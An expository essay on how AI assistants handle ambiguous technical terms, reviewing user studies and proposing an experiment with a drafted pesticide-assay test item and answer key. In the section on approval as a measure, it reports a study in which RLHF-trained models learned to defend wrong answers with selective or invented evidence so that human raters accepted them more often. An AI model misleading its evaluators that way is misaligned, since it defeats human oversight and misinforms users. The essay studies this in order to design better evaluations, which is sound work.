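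The assistant can also ask what the technician is trying to achieve. Pranav M R and colleagues note that a question's value depends on what the user wants the result for. If someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalogue, asking about the table is more useful than asking about the food. Similarly, if the assistant asks "What will be different if this works?", the technician might reply "We'll stop missing infected patients", which identifies the diagnostic sense without either of them using the word.

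If the technician can't answer that either, more questions won't help, because only the supervisor knows. The assistant can instead write a message for the technician to send: "When you asked for more sensitivity, did you want us to miss fewer positive samples, detect smaller amounts, or get a bigger change in signal between concentrations?"

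## Stating an assumed meaning or covering several

An assistant that answers without asking still has to decide how much to tell the user about the meaning it assumed. To "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?", it could send any of these replies:

| Form | Full reply |
|---|---|
| Vague hedge | "Move the cut-off so that more samples count as positive, and expect more false positives. This may vary by field, so check that it suits your assay." |
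| Stated reading | "I take sensitivity to mean the share of true cases detected, not the smallest amount your assay can pick up. To detect more true cases, move the cut-off so that more samples count as positive, and expect more false positives." |
| Branched answer | "That depends on the problem. If the assay misses samples that should be positive, move the cut-off so that more samples count as positive, and expect more false positives. If different concentrations give almost the same signal, use a probe that responds more strongly. If small amounts look the same as blanks, reduce the noise in your blanks." |

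"This may vary by field" doesn't help the technician decide what to do, because it leaves out what varies and which field the advice assumes. If the assistant states which meaning it assumed, the user can correct it. A chemist, for example, can reply, "No, I need to detect smaller amounts." The answer that covers several meanings works even without a correction, provided the technician knows which of the three problems the assay has.

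An unstated assumption is probably hardest to spot in a long, well-referenced answer. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three "deep research" agents, which search many sources and write a report. It warns that when a request leaves out details, these agents may answer a broader or different question, usually without indicating that anything was missing. It recommends that agents make their assumptions visible.

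### A test of partial definitions

The closest test of a one-line definition comes from survey research. In a laboratory experiment by Lind, Schober and Conrad (2001), 48 people answered ten questions about fictional households and purchases. One was "How many people live in this house?", and in a hard case the family had a child away at college.

One group saw only the question. A second group also saw the part of the official definition that settled the case, an instruction not to count people living away at school. A third group saw the question with a part that didn't help, an instruction to count live-in servants. Everyone could click for the full definition. The table shows the results for hard cases.

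| What people saw | Looked up the full definition | Answered correctly | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.0% | 42.2% | 25.9 seconds |
| Question and irrelevant part | 42.7% | 47.4% | 35.1 seconds |
| Question and relevant part | 21.4% | 85% | 33.7 seconds |

The 85% comes from *Clarification features*, an online review of survey methods, and the other figures from Conrad and Schober.

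The irrelevant part apparently made people suspect the word was more complicated than it looked. But they looked up the definition almost as often in easy cases (37.0%), and the gain in accuracy was too small to be reliable. They answered about as quickly as the group that had no reason to open the full definition, so Conrad and Schober suspect that many people opened it without reading enough of it. A vague hedge would probably do no better, since it raises the same suspicion and offers no definition to open.

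The relevant part doubled accuracy and added about eight seconds per question, and people didn't need to look anything up. A stated reading should therefore include the detail that separates the possible meanings. "I take sensitivity to mean how well your assay performs" is as unhelpful as the sentence about servants because it fits all three senses, whereas "the share of true cases detected" fits only one.

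It can also help to say which meaning the assistant is not using. The useful sentence in the household question specified whom *not* to count, and "not the smallest amount your assay can pick up" rules out a meaning in the same way. A short sentence has room for only one such contrast, so the assistant should rule out the meaning the user is most likely to have intended if the assumed one is wrong.

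The 85% figure is not an estimate of how many users would correct an assistant. The researchers knew which detail each person needed, and the definition was always right, so people only had to apply it. A technician has to notice that the stated meaning is wrong, which is harder.

### Where to put the stated reading

An assistant should state the meaning it has assumed before it gives advice. *Clarifying Survey Questions*, a dissertation on where to place definitions, found some evidence that people anticipate the end of a question and ignore clarification that follows it. Similarly, a technician who has already read "move the cut-off" may stop reading before reaching the assumed meaning.

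It should also be in the reply itself, not behind a link. *Clarification features* describes an experiment with about 3,050 people in which survey questions used ordinary words with available definitions. When the definition appeared as the pointer passed over the word, 36.5% of people opened at least one. When they had to click, only 8.9% did. (Some of the 36.5% may have opened a definition by accident.)

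Short definitions are more likely to be worth including. In *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, Spiegelman and Conrad (2025) compared several formats for definitions in a web survey of 1,014 people. For example, the long definition of watching television was a dense 63-word paragraph, while the short one used 30 words in three bullet points, with the key phrases in bold. Among people who saw only written definitions, 65% of those with the short format stayed on the page long enough to read everything, compared with 29% of those with the long one.

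Part of that difference is automatic, because a shorter text takes less time to read. But people with the short definitions also spent longer on the 12 questions, with a median total of 160 seconds against 130, so they probably did read more. Their answers matched the definitions only slightly better than the answers of people who saw the paragraphs. Both groups did better than people who saw no definition.

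Attention also fell after the first question. With the short format, 88% of people spent long enough on the first definition, but between 40% and 76% did so on each later one. Readers' attention would probably fall in the same way if an assistant opened every reply with a definition. Conrad and colleagues found that people who looked up a definition looked up more if the first one had been useful. This is a good reason for an assistant to state its assumed meaning only where another meaning would change the advice.

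### Answers that cover several meanings

Research on covering several meanings began with general knowledge questions. AmbigQA (2020) recorded more than one correct answer for each ambiguous question, and ASQA (2022) required models to combine the answers in a single long reply. Saparina and Lapata (2025) argue in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that such replies tend to be wordy and unclear about which answer belongs to which meaning.

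Researchers trained a model to label each answer with the meaning it assumes, so the user only has to find the right label. In one example, a user has been asking about Bohemia's rule over Silesia and then asks, "What other state ruled it?" The model gives three answers: "Greater Moravia" if the user means the state before Bohemia, "the early Polish state" if they mean the one after, and "the Holy Roman Empire" if they mean the ruler in the 14th century.

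Saparina and Lapata score replies on recall, here the share of the valid answers that the model finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are valid. Suppose a model gives four suggestions for the assay: move the cut-off, use a stronger probe, run more samples and buy a new reader. If only the first two are among the three valid answers, recall is 2/3 and precision is 2/4. They also measure full coverage, the share of questions for which the model finds every valid answer. This reply would fail on that measure because it misses one.

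Training rewarded the model for recall on ambiguous questions and for precision on clear ones. This taught it to offer alternatives when they exist and not to invent any for clear questions. The table compares the trained model, which has 4 billion parameters, with the best result from a 235-billion-parameter model that was given only instructions. One test used questions in conversation, and the other used requests to search a database.

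| Test and model | Recall, ambiguous | Precision, ambiguous | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, large model with instructions | 66.2% | 49.7% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
| Conversation, small trained model | 78.1% | 53.5% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Database, large model with instructions | 46.2% | 48.9% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Database, small trained model | 82.4% | 77.5% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

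Training helped the small model find more of the valid answers. But in conversation, its precision on clear questions was only 40.7%, which implies that it typically gave at least two answers when one was enough. The training data may have contributed, since it contained three ambiguous examples for every clear one. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving extra answers is better than silently making a wrong assumption. That seems right for a single risky question, but a user who often gets needless alternatives may stop reading the labels.

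Three people checked 172 pairs of labels and answers, and judged that the label fitted the answer about 91% of the time. They were told to accept a label that explained a wrong answer, because a reader can reject a wrong answer more easily if its meaning is clear. The model sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" as a label and "Unknown" as the answer, which is a vague hedge formatted as a branched answer. Other labels only paraphrased the question.

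Dutta and colleagues left replies that cover several meanings out of their tests of clarifying questions. They reason that each listed answer is a separate assumption, so a reply with three answers is like guessing three times. This criticism is fair for an unlabelled list, because a technician who reads "move the cut-off, use a stronger probe and reduce the noise" may try all three. It is much less convincing when each answer begins with the problem it solves. A chemist with a different problem can then skip the advice that begins "if the assay misses samples that should be positive".

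### When a branched answer becomes too long

Saparina and Lapata set a limit of five meanings and suggest asking a clarifying question when there are more. Their results provide little evidence about whether five is the right limit, because the ambiguous questions in the two tests had only 2.2 or 2.3 valid answers on average and never more than four.

Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQuA*, looked at when people think a reply should cover every possible meaning and when it should ask which one is meant. Their dataset contains questions about photographs. If someone asks "What is this player doing right now?" about a picture of two baseball players, the recommended reply describes both. If someone asks "What shape is this furniture?" about a crowded room, the recommendation is to ask which piece they mean. In general, the recommendation in the dataset is to list the possibilities when there are two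 or three, and to ask when there are five or more.

Workers then chose the best type of reply for 200 of the questions. They agreed with the dataset on 98 of the 100 it labeled for a direct answer, but on only 32 of the 50 labeled for a list and 32 of the 50 labeled for a question. Many of the disagreements involved three or four possibilities. The instructions had told workers to list the possibilities when the number was small, so the results show how people interpret "small" more than which reply they would naturally prefer.

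"Sensitivity" has three meanings, which is close to that boundary, so the length of the advice should probably decide whether the assistant covers them all. A baseball player's action can be described in a few words, but a laboratory procedure can take a page. The branched answer at the start of this section would be better as three bullet points, because it has 58 words, nearly as many as the television paragraph that most people didn't stay to read. If each meaning needs a full procedure, the assistant should describe the three problems in a line each and give the procedure only for the one the technician picks. If it can't wait for a reply, it can give the procedure for the most likely meaning and state that meaning at the top.

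None of these studies compared stating an assumed meaning with covering several for people who then had to act on the answer, so the evidence for choosing between them is indirect. Stating one meaning seems better when it is much more likely than the others, and covering several seems better when they are all plausible and the advice for each is short.

### The cost of too many definitions

An assistant could explain every term instead of choosing which ones to explain. *ParseJargon* (Song, Au and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar in online meetings. The system uses a language model to pick out jargon as people speak and show short definitions beside the video. A personalised version removes terms that the listener probably knows, based on one sentence about their education or job.

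Seven people at a technology company each recorded a ten-minute talk about their work and watched the other six talks. This gave 42 viewings, 14 for each version. The last two rows of the table come from a longer account of the same experiment, *Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings* (2025). For those rows, viewers wrote a takeaway and a question, and the speaker graded both without knowing who wrote them. All ratings are out of 5.

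| Measure | No definitions | Generic definitions | Personalised definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms defined per talk | – | 22.6 | 9.7 |
| Definitions that viewers found helpful | – | 47% | 78% |
| Viewers' rating of their own comprehension | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Viewers' rating of their engagement | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Relevance of takeaways and questions | 3.64 | 4.43 | 4.39 |
| Depth of takeaways and questions | 3.25 | 3.68 | 4.04 |

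Generic definitions improved comprehension, but engagement fell. In interviews, six participants said the number of definitions overwhelmed them, and one found it offensive that "the system treats me like I know nothing". Personalised definitions scored higher than generic ones for both comprehension and engagement. The differences in engagement were not statistically significant, so the interviews are the stronger evidence that too many definitions put people off.

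According to the speakers' grades, the generic version improved the relevance of what viewers wrote as much as the personalised version did, so people evidently learned from the definitions even if they found them annoying. Viewers found about 10 definitions per talk helpful in the generic version but fewer than 8 in the personalised one, which suggests that filtering removed some they needed.

The filter would be especially risky for overloaded terms, because it removes words the listener probably knows. A chemist knows the word "sensitivity", so the filter might remove it from a talk where it means the share of infected patients who test positive. An assistant should instead check whether the meaning the user knows is the one that applies.

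A job title is also a weak guide to what someone knows. For *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2024) had 11 computer science researchers rate how well they knew terms from 100 abstracts, collecting more than 10,000 ratings. Familiarity varied widely, even among people in the same subfield. Models predicted familiarity most accurately when they had information about the individual researcher, such as their publications, but the task remained difficult. An assistant may learn more from how the user has written about the assay so far than from "I'm a chemist".

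### When the explanation needs explaining

Both forms fail if the user can't understand the definitions. "I take sensitivity to mean the slope of the calibration curve" is precise enough for a chemist to correct at once, but a technician who doesn't know what a calibration curve is can't tell whether it matches what the supervisor wanted, and may accept it because it sounds expert. A branched answer that labels its branches "diagnostic" and "analytical" has the same problem, as does a clarifying question that uses those names.

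Even "the share of true cases detected" could confuse someone who connects "detected" with the detection limit. An example is safer, such as "If 100 samples contain the virus, I take sensitivity to mean how many of them test positive." For the slope, the assistant could write, "I take sensitivity to mean how much the signal changes when you double the concentration." The technician can compare either sentence with lab results.

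The technical name is still worth including in brackets after the plain description. The technician may not need it, but the supervisor will recognise "limit of detection", and it is the phrase to search for in the protocol.

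## Testing whether users who cannot check an answer are misled

To find out which kind of reply best protects a technician who can't check the advice, researchers need to observe what people do after reading it. The usual evaluations don't measure this. "Lower the cut-off" gets full marks on an accuracy test if a diagnostics specialist wrote the reference answer, even when a chemist asked the question. Users who don't notice that the assistant misread their question also have no reason to give it a low satisfaction rating.

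### Why approval is a poor measure

In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), three people rated 150 conversations in which AI agents handled retail or airline requests from simulated customers. A largely automatic check of the company's database then determined whether each agent had completed the task. The agents had failed in 57.5% of the conversations that the raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so a good rating did not help predict success.

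A language model that saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions was a better judge. In a larger set of conversations, 40.2% failed, but among those the model approved, only 20.0% did. Someone judging the answer to the assay question likewise needs to know what the supervisor wanted.

People also struggle to judge medical answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers.

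Training a model to win approval can make its wrong answers harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge a model's answers about long passages, with three minutes for each. On questions the model got wrong both before and after this training, readers accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The model's accuracy had barely changed, but it had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

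The models in that experiment were small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not apply to current ones. But a rater can still approve an answer that misreads "sensitivity" and contains no invented evidence, because the rater may misread the term in the same way.

Records of real conversations are also not enough to tell whether users were misled. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they show what users write next but little about what users believe or later decide. If a technician leaves after reading "lower the cut-off", researchers can't tell from the log whether the technician changed the cut-off or went to find the supervisor.

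### How wording changes trust

Several experiments have measured what people believe about answers they can't easily check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about errors that the models' explanations didn't convey.

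Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A branched answer, which covers more than one meaning of a term, is longer than an answer that silently assumes one meaning, so users could trust it more simply because it looks thorough.

Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at recognising doubtful answers when the wording matched the model's confidence, with phrases such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. They estimated this by selecting the cases in which wording and confidence happened to match. But the matched wording didn't help people choose better answers themselves. When people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A technician is in a stronger position when the doubt is about what a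 supervisor meant, because the technician may have evidence that the model lacks.

Expressing doubt can also make people less likely to rely on an answer, whether or not it is right. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the start of an answer and chose whether to rely on the rest or look it up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) reprints the results for five subjects. People relied on the answer 83% to 90% of the time after confident wording, 50% to 60% after moderately confident wording, and 6% to 15% after weak wording. They decided before seeing the full answer, so these differences show how people respond to tone. A vague hedge on every reply might therefore reduce reliance on good advice as much as on bad.

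The form of the warning matters too. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was unsure of made people agree with it more often. Showing a score for each step of the model's reasoning led people to do fewer web searches and open fewer links, perhaps because they felt the answer had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved people's answers.

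*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people that compared a standard disclaimer with fuller explanations of the risks of using AI for health information. The explanations lowered trust but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on AI. A vague hedge could likewise lower a technician's trust in an answer without helping them decide whether to rely on it.

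### When people have to make a decision

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) went beyond trust and measured people's decisions. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches.

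Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in less than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The conversations suggest two reasons for the drop. First, people left necessary information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Second, people often failed to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly higher.

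That second problem could also affect branched answers, since they too leave the choice to the user. The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning users.

Clarifying questions have an unexpected drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as arranging for a smart lock. Half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before seeing each recommendation. Two of every three recommendations contained a planted error that broke a stated requirement. For example, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

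| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation with an error unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Later reported noticing the error | 50% | 40% |
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The difference in noticing errors could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. People who had answered questions accepted more recommendations, both correct and faulty. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and faulty recommendations was 24 percentage points, about the same as the other group's 22 points, so they weren't judging the recommendations any better.

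The effect was strongest for the topics the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those topics, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel that the assistant has dealt with that part of the task. The recommendations may also have been more appealing because they followed people's answers. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

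These questions were about preferences, and every participant could answer them. An assistant that asks about "sensitivity" would fix many misreadings that a preference question wouldn't. But if the technician picks the wrong option, the question may make them less likely to notice the mistake.

The study also shows that people rarely changed the faulty paragraph when they only suspected a problem. When people later said they had noticed the specific error, they had left the paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. That figure was 90% when they said they had only suspected a problem and 92% when they had noticed nothing. People gave these reports after the researchers had explained the errors, so hindsight may have influenced their answers.

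### Comparing non-experts with experts

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) develops sandwiching, a design for studying AI supervision when the user can't judge the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The name refers to a model whose abilities lie between those of non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand what the task is for but lack some of the knowledge to do it. They work with the model without expert help, and experts judge the result. The researchers then change how the non-experts use the model and try again.

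*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes success as how close non-experts come to what experts would achieve with the same model. In the 2022 experiments, people who consulted a model did better on two question-answering tests than either the people or the model alone. But *Confirmation bias* (2025) tried simple ways of helping human judges who worked with a stronger model and found no overall advantage. Help that seems sensible may not work, so replies that explain an assumed meaning need testing too.

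In most sandwiching experiments, the non-expert knows the goal but can't tell whether the model has met it. A technician repeating a supervisor's request may not know the goal either. To test overloaded terms, researchers therefore have to change the design by choosing the intended meaning in advance, much as Schober and Conrad did with their receipts and floor plans.

### A test for overloaded terms

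A test could compare the five kinds of reply as follows:

1. Each participant reads a scenario whose facts settle which sense of a term applies, without naming that sense.
2. They send the assistant a fixed question containing the term.
3. The assistant's first reply takes one of five forms, chosen at random for each participant: a silent assumption, a vague hedge, a stated reading, a branched answer or a clarifying question.
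4. The participant can ask the assistant anything else.
5. They make a decision for which different senses lead to different choices.
6. They rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and only then answer questions about whether they noticed a problem with the word.

Fixing the first question and reply keeps chance differences from obscuring the effect of the form. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, two people described a brain haemorrhage to the model in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. However, the test won't show how people would phrase the question themselves, which a later study could examine.

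The test instructions shouldn't mention that words can be ambiguous. In Conrad and colleagues' survey experiment, such a warning made people look up far more definitions. Here it would make every group more careful than real users are.

Each participant should also complete two control scenarios in which the term has only one plausible sense. In these scenarios, the assistant decides for itself whether to ask what the user means, answer for each possible sense, or state an assumption. The controls measure how often it asks needless questions and how much time those questions take. Without them, an assistant that asked about every term could score best.

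The main outcome is an unnoticed misreading, meaning that a participant's decision follows the wrong sense of the term and they never question the meaning, either with the assistant or in the decision itself. This is a stricter test of noticing than asking people afterwards what they noticed. In Zheng and colleagues' group without clarifying questions, people later said they had noticed 50% of the errors but had mentioned only 38% when asking for changes.

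Decision accuracy should be reported separately because people can make the wrong choice for other reasons, such as misreading the scenario. Confidence is useful mainly when compared with accuracy. A good reply should lower users' confidence when the assistant has assumed the wrong sense of a term and leave it unchanged otherwise. Time should be measured from the first reply to the decision, so that it includes answering any clarifying question.

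### An item about the assay

The running example could become this scenario:

> You have just started at a laboratory that measures a pesticide in drinking water. Clean water gives readings between 9 and 11, and water with 0.4 nanograms of pesticide per millilitre gives readings between 10 and 12. Water with 5 nanograms per millilitre gives about 20, and 10 gives about 30. Your supervisor leaves you a note before catching a flight: "The new customer needs us to find 0.4. We need more sensitivity, and we can't report clean water as contaminated. Please sort it out by Monday."

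Each participant asks, "How do I raise the sensitivity of my assay?" and later chooses one of four actions. Participants see only the first column of this table.

| Action | Sense it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report water as contaminated at a lower reading | Diagnostic | Finds more contaminated samples but flags some clean ones |
| Turn up the amplifier fivefold | Slope | Enlarges the signal and the noise equally, so the detection limit stays at 0.6 |
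| Add a wash that halves the random variation in readings | Limit of detection | Lowers the detection limit from 0.6 to 0.3 |
| Change nothing until the supervisor replies | None | Delays the work but avoids a wrong change |

The third action is correct. The figures match the earlier worked example of a detection limit. The fourth action isn't the best choice, but it doesn't count as an unnoticed misreading because the participant has realised that something needs checking.

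Half of the participants should get a second version in which the diagnostic sense is correct. In it, a clinic's test misses 12 of every 100 infected patients because their readings fall just below the cut-off. The extra wash wouldn't help, because repeat readings of the same sample hardly vary. The right action is now to lower the cut-off, since a second test catches any false positives.

Because the scenario has two versions, the same reply can be right for one participant and wrong for another. If the assistant assumes the diagnostic sense in the first three groups, it misreads the questions from the half of participants who have the water scenario. The researchers can then check whether stating the assumed meaning helps those participants without making the other half reject good advice. In the control scenario, the supervisor's note and the participant's question would use "limit of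 detection" instead of "sensitivity".

Specialists from both fields need to check the answers. An analytical chemist would probably choose the wash for the water scenario immediately. A diagnostics specialist might defend lowering the cut-off because it would find more of the contaminated samples. The sentence about clean water is meant to rule out that answer, and chemists working alone might never have noticed that the scenario needed it.

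Bean and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and in every case their lists included the intended one. For a term that two fields use differently, each panel should include specialists from both. Panelists should choose an action independently, say whether any other is defensible, and drop the item if they can't agree after revising it. Wu and Xiao's disputed answer keys show the risk of leaving this work to models.

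A small pilot can show whether an item is too easy or too hard. When Zheng and colleagues tried two kinds of error on 21 people, six found the broken requirement but only one found the factual error, so they used only broken requirements in the main study. For the assay item, some pilot participants should work without the assistant. If most of them choose the wash, the scenario gives away too much. A few specialists should also do the task with the assistant, to show how well someone who knows the field would do.

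### How many people the test needs

Suppose the assistant misreads half of the participants in the silent assumption group, and 80% of those don't notice. The rate of unnoticed misreadings is then 40%. If a stated reading lets half of the misread participants notice, the rate falls to 25%. A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

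Here $p_1$ is 0.40, $p_2$ is 0.25, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, 0.325. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that if the two replies were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is

$$n = \frac{(1.298 + 0.550)^2}{0.15^2} \approx 152$$

Five groups would need 760 people if each person contributes one ambiguous scenario. Recruiting about 800 would allow for some exclusions. Zheng and colleagues paid participants £3 for a session of about 17 minutes. At that rate, paying 800 people would cost about £2,400, so the specialists' time might well cost more.

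A group size of 152 is enough for one main comparison, such as a silent assumption against a stated reading. To compare all four other replies with the silent assumption and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, the researchers could test each comparison at the 1.25% significance level, which would require about 217 participants per group.

Ranking the better replies would take a much larger test. If 25% of people misread a term without noticing after a stated reading, and 20% do after a branched answer, detecting the difference would take about 1,094 people per group. The smaller test could show that a stated reading beats a silent assumption, but it probably couldn't settle whether to state one reading or cover several.

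If the assistant misread everyone, the rates would be 80% and 50%, and 39 people per group would be enough. But then the test could not show whether stating an assumption does harm when the assumption is right.

Giving each person several ambiguous scenarios also reduces the number of people needed, though not in proportion to the number of scenarios, because one person's results tend to be similar. With four scenarios per person and a correlation of 0.2 between a person's results, the number of outcomes required per group rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, from 152 to about 243, which takes about 61 people instead of 152. But once people notice one ambiguous word, they may start looking for others, so the first scenario is the best guide to ordinary use.

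The scenarios should cover many terms, because a test that used only "sensitivity" would measure only how people handle that word. With eight terms, 19 people in each group would see each one, which is too few to draw conclusions about a single term. If the replies work much better for some terms than for others, the test will need more terms and more people than the formula gives.

### Why simulated users are not enough

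Testing 800 simulated users would be cheaper, but they may know the jargon too well. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared real searches with searches written by eight models. On a topic about a friend worried about mad cow disease, a person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but one model's query included "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". None of the real searchers had used that term, and a person would probably learn it only from the search results.

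Such terms appeared in 97 of the 100 topics. No prompt eliminated them, but filtering the searches afterwards removed nearly all the cases the software could detect. People who checked a sample agreed with the software about 68% of the time. A simulated technician might similarly write "limit of detection" in a follow-up message, which would resolve the ambiguity the test is meant to study.

Telling a model to imitate a less knowledgeable reader doesn't work well either. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had models take reading tests in the role of a ten- or eleven-year-old. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the models scored between 96% and 99%. More capable models tended to imitate pupils less realistically.

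Bean and colleagues told their simulated patients that they had no medical knowledge, but they still named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did with the same assistants. The simulated patients' scores also didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult, so subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't have corrected the results.

Similar problems arise with simulated users outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers put more specific information into their messages than real customers do, which leaves the assistant less ambiguity to resolve. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated assistants' performance on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

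Simulated users also differ from people in when they trust an answer. When Wang and Hu repeated the Rel-A.I. experiment with models in place of people, one model looked up every answer and another relied on the assistant at least 66% of the time, even after weak wording. A different method came closest to matching the human results, but it was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. That error is larger than the 15-point fall in unnoticed misreadings that the proposed test is designed to detect.

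Researchers could still use simulated users to find software faults, or scenarios in which the assistant replies unexpectedly, before recruiting paid participants.
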